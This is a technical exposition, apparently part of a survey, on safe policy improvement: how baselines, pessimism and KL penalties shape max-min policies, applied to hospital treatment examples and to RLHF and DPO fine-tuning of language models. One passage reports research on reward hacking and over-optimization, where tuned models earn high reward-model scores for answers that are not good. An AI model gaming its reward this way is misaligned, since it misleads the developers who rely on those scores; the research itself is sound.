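A change that improves the average outcome in every group can still harm some individuals. Suppose a perfect randomized trial finds that 60% of similar patients recover on drug A and 70% on drug B. If everyone who recovers on A would also recover on B, switching from A to B harms nobody. But it may be that 30% of patients recover only on A, 40% recover only on B, and 30% recover on either. In that case, the switch would prevent 30% of patients from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, because each patient's outcome can be observed on only one of the drugs.

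If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the recovery rates, the share of patients harmed by the switch lies between

$$\max(0,\; p_A - p_B) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p_A,\; 1 - p_B)$$

which here means between 0 and 30%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives bounds of this kind and ways to estimate them from data. A larger trial would estimate the two ends more precisely without bringing them any closer together. This uncertainty remains even when randomization has removed all confounding.

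It matters to anyone who considers causing harm worse than failing to help. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, use the principle "do no harm" as their example. On this view, causing the death of a patient who would have survived without treatment is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life. The value of a policy then depends on what would have happened to each patient under the other decision, so the data can only place it within a range.

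In the trial above, let $H$ be the share of patients who recover only on A. The share who recover only on B is then $H + 0.1$. If each harmed patient counts $k$ times as much as each patient helped, the value of switching is

$$(H + 0.1) - kH = 0.1 - (k-1)H$$

With $k = 1$, the value is 0.1 whatever $H$ is. With $k = 2$, it ranges from −0.2 to 0.1, so a hospital that maximizes worst-case improvement keeps drug A. The hospital switches only if $k$ is below about 1.33.

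A hospital that promised never to make any patient worse off would need the upper limit on $H$ to be zero. That happens only if nobody recovers on the current drug or everybody recovers on the new one, so the promise would rule out almost every change in treatment.

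## Fine-tuning language models from preference comparisons

Developers who fine-tune language models often have only people's choices between pairs of answers, whereas the court and clinic records include an outcome for each person. These choices are evidence of how much better one answer is than another, but not of how good either is. The worst-case return therefore has no definite value until the developers decide which answer counts as zero, and that decision acts as a hidden baseline.

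### From choices to a reward model

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. This starting model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model to raise the average score of its answers.

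The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. Each episode therefore has one step, so reward and return are the same, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. The starting model is the natural baseline because the developers could release it unchanged. It is also the logging policy if it wrote the answers that people compared.

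Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If $r(x,a)$ is the reward of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,a)-r(x,b)]}}$$

An answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding any constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to a prompt $x$ leaves them unchanged, and comparisons can't determine the constant no matter how many are collected.

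The constant doesn't change which policy is best when developers maximize a single fitted reward, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It matters when an adversary chooses among several plausible reward functions, because each can have a different constant.

### How the choice of zero changes the max-min policy

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a and b, and two reward functions remain plausible given the comparisons. Under one, b scores 1 lower than a, and under the other it scores 2 higher.

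| | Reward if b is worse | Reward if b is better | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a set to zero: answer a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a set to zero: answer b | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| With b set to zero: answer a | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| With b set to zero: answer b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max-min picks answer a if a's reward is set to zero and answer b if b's reward is set to zero, even though the data are the same. Setting a's reward to zero subtracts the return of the policy that always answers a, so max-min then maximizes the worst-case improvement over that policy.

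Other conventions give other policies:

| What the developers set to zero | How often the max-min policy answers b |
|---|---|
| Answer a | 0% |
| Answer b | 100% |
| The average of the two answers | 50% |
| The worse answer in each reward function | 33% |
| The better answer in each reward function | 67% |

Setting the average reward to zero makes choosing at random the baseline, while setting the better answer's reward to zero turns max-min into minimax regret. If the developers require only that rewards lie between 0 and some large maximum, the adversary lowers all the rewards until the worse answer's reward is 0. Without that requirement, the adversary can lower them without limit, so every policy has a worst case of minus infinity.

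Minimax regret and worst-case improvement over a named baseline both avoid this problem because the constant cancels. But max-min has no default benchmark with preference data, so the developers have to choose one.

### Three ways to subtract a reference

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$ of known features of the prompt and answer. They subtract a reference vector $v$ from the features:

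$$\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\theta^\top\left(\phi(x,\pi(x)) - v\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is a confidence set around the fitted weights. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi$ by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\left\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\left(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v\right)\right\|$$

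The first factor is the error in the weights after $n$ comparisons with $d$ features, where $B$ limits the size of the weights and $\lambda$ is a small constant that the user chooses. Here $\gamma$, which is not a discount factor, shrinks exponentially as the possible rewards grow, because when one answer is far better, nearly everyone chooses it and the choices give little information about how much better it is. The second factor measures coverage. The matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes the feature differences between the compared answers, and the factor is large if $\pi$ differs from $v$ in ways that those comparisons didn't test.

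Zhu and colleagues illustrate the need for $v$ with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The comparisons give information only about the second feature, and the first acts as the missing constant. With $v=0$, the coverage factor grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. Setting $v$ to the second answer's features keeps the factor at or below 1.

They also say that subtracting a constant vector $v$ from the features doesn't change the resulting policy. This is true for a single reward function, but not for their max-min problem. Suppose the estimated advantage of b over a is 0.5, with a possible error of 1.5. The advantage then lies between −1 and 2, as in the earlier example, and the algorithm picks whichever answer's feature vector is used as $v$. Their rule of thumb, to use the most common feature vector in the data, is therefore a choice of baseline. If developers instead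 set $v$ to the starting model's average features, the coverage factor is zero for the starting model, and the bound guarantees that the tuned model does at least as well.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow more general reward functions, including neural networks. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that explains the choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and they subtract the average reward under a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

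$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{U}} \left(J_r(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r]\right)$$

Zhan and colleagues subtract a reference because the comparisons leave the reward of a single answer undetermined. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same for the same reason. ATAC, the relatively pessimistic algorithm tested on simulated robots, also subtracts a reference, but Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance superficial because ATAC does so to obtain a safety guarantee. However, their objective maximizes worst-case improvement over the reference, so the same safety proof applies to it.

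Their bound on the shortfall relative to any other policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ comparisons and depends on how well the data cover the difference between that policy and the reference. Good coverage is hard to get for long answers, because a model that is only 1.1 times as likely as the data to choose each of 100 words is about 14,000 times as likely to write the whole answer. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step isn't enough when people judge only complete answers.

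One recommendation is to take the reference from the recorded answers, which guarantees that the tuned model does no worse than the logging policy. If the starting model already writes better answers than the recorded ones, the tuned model could do worse than the starting model without violating that guarantee. Developers can avoid this by using the starting model as the reference. They can generate as many answers from it as they need to compute its average reward, without asking anyone to judge them.

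The objective of Zhan and colleagues is hard to compute in general. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the strict uncertainty set with a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,a)-r(x,a_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + \mathcal{L}(r)\right\}$$

Answer $a$ comes from the new policy and $a_0$ from a baseline policy. The term $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the error in predicting people's choices, so the adversary may pick any reward function but incurs a penalty if it fits those choices poorly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy is from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The formula therefore uses two reference policies, the starting model that the new policy is kept close to and the baseline that it has to beat.

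With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall from any policy $\pi$ is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the difference between $\pi$ and the baseline, and $\iota$ grows with the variety of possible reward functions. For the baseline itself $C$ is zero, but the bound still allows a loss, because some reward function may fit the data slightly better than the true one. This loss is small only with a great deal of data. If $R$ is 5, so that people prefer the best answer to the worst 99.3% of the time, it takes more than 20 million comparisons before the bound at 95% confidence is below the largest possible loss. The larger of Liu and colleagues' two datasets has about 60,000 prompts.

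### A limit on distance is not a guarantee of improvement

Ordinary RLHF also includes a KL penalty. It maximizes the fitted reward $\hat r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, which gives

$$\pi(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}$$

The purpose is to keep the policy near answers that the reward model scores reliably. This makes sense if the starting model wrote the compared answers, because staying close to that model then means staying close to the data.

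However, the penalty doesn't depend on how certain the reward estimates are. Suppose the starting model answers b 10% of the time, and b's estimated advantage is again 0.5, with a plausible range from −1 to 2. The tuned model answers b 15% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 94% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. If b is really worse by 1, the tuned model's average reward is 0.05 lower than the starting model's with $\beta=1$ and 0.84 lower with $\beta=0.1$. Any finite $\beta$ would cause some loss in this case. Maximizing worst-case improvement over the starting model would leave b at 10%.

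If further comparisons narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, the policy that maximizes worst-case improvement would always answer b. The penalized policy with $\beta=1$ would still answer b only 15% of the time, because the estimate hasn't changed.

Limiting the KL divergence between two policies limits the difference between their average rewards. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where $R$ is the reward range. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a loss or gain of up to 10% of the range. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound is at least $R$, so it excludes nothing.

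*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a large loss. A starting model produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model's average acceptability is 0.743. A faulty reward model ranks the third output highest, so as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the tuned model's acceptability falls to 0.4.

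Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO inverts the formula for the penalized policy to write the reward of an answer as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute, and DPO is possible only because the term cancels in every comparison.

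Liu and colleagues show how DPO can fail with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, so its return is 0.675. In the only comparison in the data, a person preferred the first answer to the second. DPO reduces the second answer's probability to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the probability between the first and third answers. An even split fits the comparison perfectly but has a return of 0.5, below the starting model's.

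The DPO loss doesn't penalize the third answer because that answer appears in no comparison. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites proofs that DPO needs better coverage than methods that sample from the model during training, because without that coverage DPO can't effectively keep the policy near the starting model.

Under certain conditions on the reward functions, Liu and colleagues' adversarial objective is equivalent to adding an imitation term to the DPO loss. Their practical method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), imitates the preferred answers in the data, so those answers are its baseline. In the example, RPO always gives the first answer and earns 1. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would choose the second answer 38% of the time. In that case, RPO would always give the second answer and earn 0.5, so it too can earn less than the starting model.

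*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, VPO, in which a "calibration" distribution of answers plays a role similar to the baseline's. VPO's guarantee also requires sufficient coverage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) criticizes RLHF and DPO for treating the estimated reward as exact, and proposes a pessimistic version of DPO that doesn't require knowing which policy produced the data.

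### Did tuned models fall below their starting models?

Liu and colleagues tested DPO and RPO on two starting models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each model, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 150 prompts held out from training.

| Share of comparisons won | Mistral-based model | Gemma-based model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| RPO against the starting model | 79.0% | 71.7% |
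| RPO against DPO | 56.0% | 54.0% |

By this measure, neither method fell below the starting model. The same was true on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The Mistral-based model rose from 5.09 to 7.28 with DPO and 7.38 with RPO, and the Gemma-based model rose from 7.27 to 7.69 with DPO and 7.92 with RPO. Since ordinary DPO also improved on both starting models, these tests don't show that pessimism was necessary to avoid falling below them.

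A high win rate doesn't prove the average reward rose. If a tuned model's reward is 0.1 higher on 79% of prompts and 1 lower on the rest, its average reward falls by 0.13. GPT-4's judgments may also differ from people's.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests whether a KL penalty on distance from the starting model is necessary. Its method, PET, makes the reward model pessimistic before optimizing the policy. With PET, the policy trained without the penalty performed better than the one trained with it, despite moving far from the starting model. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty left training vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores for answers that aren't good. This suggests that distance is harmful mainly when the reward model overrates unfamiliar answers. But the comparison is between two tuned policies, so it doesn't establish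 that either was better than the starting model.

A model can lose part of its earlier gain during training and still be better than it was at the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger reward model. The textbook recommends checking the final system with new human judgments as well as its reward-model score.

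Such a check can measure improvement directly. Developers can give the tuned model and the starting model the same new prompts and ask people which answer is better. The missing constant cancels in each comparison. With 150 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points on either side of the win rate. That is narrow enough to confirm that the tuned models beat their starting models in GPT-4's judgments, but too wide to confirm that RPO beat DPO.

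## The methods ranked by conservatism

A KL penalty keeps a tuned language model close to its starting model, while a pessimistic reward model lowers the scores of answers that people have rarely judged. Researchers call both approaches conservative, but the word can mean either reluctance to leave the baseline or caution about poorly known outcomes. A method can guard strongly against poorly known outcomes without doing anything to stay close to the baseline.

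### Two senses of conservatism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, analyze one family of methods for each sense. Both families subtract a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, from a policy's estimated value. In the uncertainty-aware family, the penalty measures how poorly the data determine the rewards and transitions the policy would meet. In the proximal family, the penalty is the distance between the policy's action probabilities and the recorded ones, divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$.

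The proximal penalty is severe at full strength. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, moving 1% of the decisions in a state to another action incurs a penalty of 4 per step, although a step can earn at most 1. Buckman and colleagues note that the method is the same as imitation whenever $\alpha$ is at least $1-\gamma$. Even with unlimited data, the method may never reach the best policy.

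The two families can also recommend opposite changes. Suppose the hospital's charts contain a few cases that an expert treated and very many that trainees treated at random. According to Buckman and colleagues, imitation performs worse when there are enough random records, while an uncertainty-aware method still performs much like the expert. In this example, patients benefit because the method that is cautious about outcomes departs from the logging policy.

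Buckman and colleagues regard the proximal family as a special case of the uncertainty-aware one, with a trivial estimate of uncertainty. This is reasonable when the baseline produced plenty of data, because departing from it then leads to less familiar outcomes. But when the baseline's own outcomes are poorly known, a policy can stay close to the baseline without avoiding uncertainty.

Max-min without a test is very cautious about outcomes, since it scores every policy by its worst plausible model. But it gives the baseline no preference over other candidates. A baseline with poorly known results is easily replaced, as in Problem A, so greater caution about outcomes can make the chosen policy more likely to do worse than the baseline.

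### Three problems

In Problem A, the return of current practice is uncertain and the older drug's return is known. In Problem B, the two policies share all the uncertainty. Problem C reverses Problem A. The baseline earns 5 in both plausible models, while an operation that surgeons have rarely tried earns 20 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

The table shows how much each method changes the return relative to the baseline. Where two numbers appear, the result depends on which model is true. The nominal model gives the two plausible models equal weight.

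| Method | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | Keeps the baseline | +1 | −5 or +15 |
| Max-min, no test | −7 or +1 | +1 | Keeps the baseline |
| Max-min with the separate-bounds test | Keeps the baseline | Keeps the baseline | Keeps the baseline |
| Worst-case improvement | Keeps the baseline | +1 | Keeps the baseline |
| Approximate algorithm | Keeps the baseline | +1 | Keeps the baseline |
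| Baseline bootstrapping | Keeps the baseline | +1 | Keeps the baseline |
| Minimax regret | −0.875 or +0.125 | +1 | −3.75 or +11.25 |

In Problem C, the operation's average return is 10, so the nominal optimum is to give it to everyone. If a share $q$ of patients has the operation, the regret is $15(1-q)$ if it works and $5q$ if it doesn't. The minimax-regret choice is $q = 3/4$, where both regrets are 3.75.

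Max-min favors the option whose return is known, so it keeps the baseline in Problem C and abandons it in Problem A. Someone who tested max-min only on problems like C, with a well-documented baseline and a risky alternative, would conclude that it protects current practice.

The row for baseline bootstrapping applies when both preparations in Problem B have enough records and the operation in Problem C has too few. If surgeons had performed the operation four times and the threshold were three, bootstrapping would choose the same policy as the nominal optimum and could lose 5.

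### An order by reluctance to change

For several of the methods, one can prove which leaves the baseline more readily. Each of them gives every policy a score and leaves the baseline only if some policy scores above zero. Write $\Delta_M(\pi)$ for the improvement $J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_B)$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ for the approximate algorithm's modified set, in which the baseline's transitions equal their estimates. The highest scores then satisfy

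$$\max_\pi \min_{M\in\mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi) - \max_{M\in\mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi_B) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{M\in\mathcal{U}} \Delta_M(\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{M\in\tilde{\mathcal{U}}} \Delta_M(\pi) \;\le\; \max_\pi \Delta_{\hat M}(\pi)$$

From left to right, the terms are the highest scores under max-min with the separate-bounds test, worst-case improvement, the approximate algorithm and the nominal optimum. The first inequality is the separate-bounds inequality. The others hold because $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ is a subset of $\mathcal{U}$ that contains the nominal model, and a minimum over fewer models can't be lower. So if max-min passes the test, worst-case improvement also replaces the baseline, and whenever worst-case improvement replaces it, so do the approximate algorithm and the nominal optimum.

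Petrik and colleagues describe the reward-adjusted model with the test as even more conservative than max-min with the test, because a policy's score after the deductions is never higher than the policy's worst-case return.

The scores of the alternatives in the three problems follow the same order:

| Method | Older drug (A) | Better preparation (B) | Rare operation (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min with the separate-bounds test | −7 | −19 | −5 |
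| Worst-case improvement | −7 | +1 | −5 |
| Approximate algorithm | −3 | +1 | −5 |
| Nominal optimum | −3 | +1 | +5 |

The approximate algorithm scores the older drug at −3 because it treats the return of current practice as exactly 6, the average of 10 and 2.

Max-min without the test also replaces the baseline whenever worst-case improvement does, because a policy that is better than the baseline by some margin in every plausible model also has a higher worst-case return. But max-min can't be ranked against the nominal optimum, since it replaces the baseline in Problem A and keeps it in Problem C, while the nominal optimum does the opposite. Minimax regret can't be ranked in this order either, because its choice doesn't depend on which policy is the baseline.

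Chow and colleagues proposed a similar ranking in 2015 and found that less conservative methods take more computing. Solving the reward-adjusted model takes a number of steps that grows as $|A||S|^2/(1-\gamma)$, while for max-min the number grows as $|A||S|^3\log|S|/(1-\gamma)$. With 1,000 states, the second expression is about 7,000 times the first. Exact worst-case improvement is NP-hard and can take far longer than either.

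The order says only which methods leave the baseline, and a less reluctant method doesn't always earn more. Suppose the baseline and two alternatives have these returns:

| | Return in first model | Return in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0 |
| Steady alternative | 3 | 3 |
| Variable alternative | 4 | 2 |

Max-min selects the steady alternative, which passes the separate-bounds test because 3 is more than 2. Worst-case improvement selects the variable alternative, which gains 2 in both models. If the second model is true, max-min, the more conservative method, earns 3 and worst-case improvement earns 2. Both methods do better than the baseline.

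### Methods whose place depends on their settings

The count threshold sets how conservative baseline bootstrapping is. With a threshold of zero, the method returns the nominal optimum, and with a threshold above every count, it returns the baseline. Raising the threshold can only make the method more conservative, because the policy must then copy the baseline on more state-action pairs.

When the two offers average 0.50 and 0.58, worst-case improvement switches to offer 2 after about 610 records of that offer, and max-min with the test switches after about 830. Baseline bootstrapping would switch at the same point as either method if its threshold were set to that method's number. But if offer 2's average were 0.66, worst-case improvement would switch after only about 150 records, while bootstrapping would still switch only at its threshold. No single threshold reproduces worst-case improvement,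 because the number of records bootstrapping requires doesn't depend on the size of the estimated gain.

At the same threshold, the relaxed version of bootstrapping is never more conservative than the original, because it allows every policy the original allows. It is also usually safer, but this has only been shown experimentally. Laroche and colleagues found the original slightly better when a random policy had collected the data. They explain that a competent baseline tends to choose better actions more often, so its rare actions are usually poor and the relaxed version benefits from dropping them. In random data, an action's rarity doesn't indicate that it is poor.

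The approximate algorithm's rank depends on the nominal model and the baseline. In Problem A, it switches to the older drug if the nominal model gives $M_1$ a weight below 1/8, because current practice then appears to earn less than 3. If the baseline gives every action some probability, the algorithm returns the nominal optimum. Its good results on the website grid and in battery trading therefore don't establish its rank for other problems or baselines.

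An uncertainty penalty can also produce either kind of behavior. When Scholl and colleagues tuned DUIPI for performance on the river, they subtracted only 0.5 standard deviations from each action's value, which corresponds to about 69% confidence if the values are normally distributed. A 99% guarantee required subtracting more than 2.33 standard deviations. With up to 50,000 recorded steps, this more cautious version only reproduced the baseline without its random actions. With 500,000 steps, its worst 1% of runs averaged 37.7, compared with 33.7 for the better budget method.

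In the budget method too, a stricter limit on the possible loss reduces the improvement, even in the worst runs. With a million steps and error bounds from counts alone, raising the guaranteed return from 21.5 to 25.5 lowered the average return of the worst 1% of runs from 32.1 to 30.9.

### What each method guarantees

Every guarantee in the table for a method with an uncertainty set assumes that the set contains the true model. A confidence bound ensures this only with probability at least $1-\delta$.

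| Method | Guarantee | Compared with | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | A limited shortfall, which grows with the largest error in any state-action pair | The best policy | Enough records of every pair |
| Max-min, no test | The highest return that any policy can guarantee | No particular policy | None |
| Max-min or reward-adjusted model, with the test | No loss | The chosen baseline | A fallback to the baseline if the test fails |
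| Worst-case improvement | No loss | The chosen baseline | The baseline is a candidate, and the algorithm finds the worst model |
| Approximate algorithm | No loss, but only if the estimated transitions under the baseline are exact | The chosen baseline | The baseline is a candidate |
| Baseline bootstrapping | A loss no larger than a tolerance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | The logging policy | The baseline produced the data |
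| Relaxed bootstrapping | None proved | – | – |
| Minimax regret | A shortfall no larger than the smallest achievable worst-case regret | The best policy | None |

Even the nominal optimum becomes safe with enough data. Laroche and colleagues derive the number of records that every state-action pair needs for its loss to be at most $\zeta$:

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

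For the river, with a tolerance of 8 and 95% confidence, this is about 517,000, a quarter of the threshold the theory requires for baseline bootstrapping. The nominal optimum therefore has the better guarantee if the records are spread evenly. Bootstrapping has the advantage when some pairs have few records. It can leave those decisions to the baseline and still change the others, whereas a single such pair invalidates the nominal optimum's guarantee.

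Buckman and colleagues explain that the nominal optimum needs good data everywhere because a single overestimated bad policy can cause a large loss if the optimizer selects it. Underestimating a bad policy does no harm. They add that most real problems have far more bad policies than good ones and the data cover few policies well, so an overestimated policy is likely to be bad.

With full pessimism, the bound no longer depends on the policy whose value is most uncertain. The chosen policy can fall short of any other policy, including the baseline, by at most twice the uncertainty in that other policy's value. The factor of two arises because the estimate from the data may already be too low by the full uncertainty, and the method may then lower it by the same amount again. For the two offers, this limit is 0.118, although the intervals allow a loss of only 0.028.

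A safety test can bound the gain over the baseline directly instead of comparing two separate bounds, so it can pass policies that the separate-bounds test rejects. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) first learns a policy that may decline to decide for some people, who get the baseline's decision instead. It then uses separate data to compute a lower confidence bound on the gain. In more than 2,000 repetitions, the method wrongly adopted a new policy at most 5% of the time.

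Most of these guarantees apply to problems with a finite number of states and a fixed dataset, as Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI*. *Deep SPI* extends the theory to neural networks that can keep collecting data, and proves that performance never falls if each update stays close enough to the current policy. The baseline is the current policy, so it changes with every update. A hospital that can't experiment can't collect new data this way. It has to rely on the offline guarantees, whose data requirements Galesloot and colleagues still described as substantial in 2026.

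### When a guaranteed minimum is the better goal

Doing at least as well as current practice is a poor goal if current practice may lead to disaster. Suppose the resistant infection in Problem A will spread through the hospital and force it to close unless the return is at least 3. Worst-case improvement still keeps current practice, which has a return of only 2 if the bacteria are resistant. Max-min chooses the older drug, which keeps the hospital open in both models.

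An organization may also need a guaranteed minimum because it has promised one in a contract, or because its former practice is no longer available. In these cases the new policy does not have to match the baseline's return.

Sometimes the hospital can raise the minimum without risking a loss to current practice. It can choose the highest worst-case return among the policies that are no worse than the baseline in any plausible model:

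$$\max_\pi \min_{M\in\mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\left[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_B)\right] \ge 0$$

The baseline always satisfies the constraint, so a solution exists. That solution is safe if the true model is in $\mathcal{U}$. Its worst-case return is also at least as high as the baseline's.

To see how this combined criterion differs from the other two, suppose three new drugs become available for the infection in Problem A:

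| | Return in $M_1$ | Return in $M_2$ | Worst-case return | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Drug X | 13 | 5 | 5 | +3 |
| Drug Y | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Drug Z | 8 | 8 | 8 | −2 |

Worst-case improvement selects drug X, max-min selects drug Z, and the combined criterion selects drug Y. Mixing the drugs doesn't change any of these choices. If the hospital had to close at any return below 6, drug X would not be enough to keep it open. Drug Z would keep it open but could return 2 less than current practice, while drug Y would keep it open without that risk.

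If drug Y were the only new drug, its worst-case improvement would be zero, the same as for current practice. Maximizing worst-case improvement could then select current practice, which returns 2 in $M_2$, even though drug Y returns 7 there and does no worse in $M_1$. The combined criterion would always select drug Y here.

Laroche and colleagues also start from a constraint on worst-case improvement but maximize the nominal return. Chow and colleagues likewise combine nominal return with a safety constraint, which they set against the baseline's known return. Either approach suits an organization that wants a good expected result and needs no guaranteed minimum above the baseline's return.

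For a single decision with a short list of plausible models, the combined criterion is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. For longer problems with a rectangular set, checking the constraint is as hard as before. A hospital could search a smaller group of policies whose safety it can verify, but it might miss the one with the highest minimum.

The combined criterion can't prevent the closure in the original Problem A. With only the older drug available, every change loses something if $M_1$ is true, so current practice is the only policy that satisfies the constraint. The hospital then has to decide how large a loss to risk. To guarantee a return of $f$, for any $f$ between 2 and 3, it must give the older drug to at least a fraction $f-2$ of patients, which loses $7(f-2)$ in $M_1$. Guaranteeing 2.5 therefore means a possible loss of up to 3.5, and guaranteeing the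 3 that would keep the hospital open means a possible loss of up to 7.
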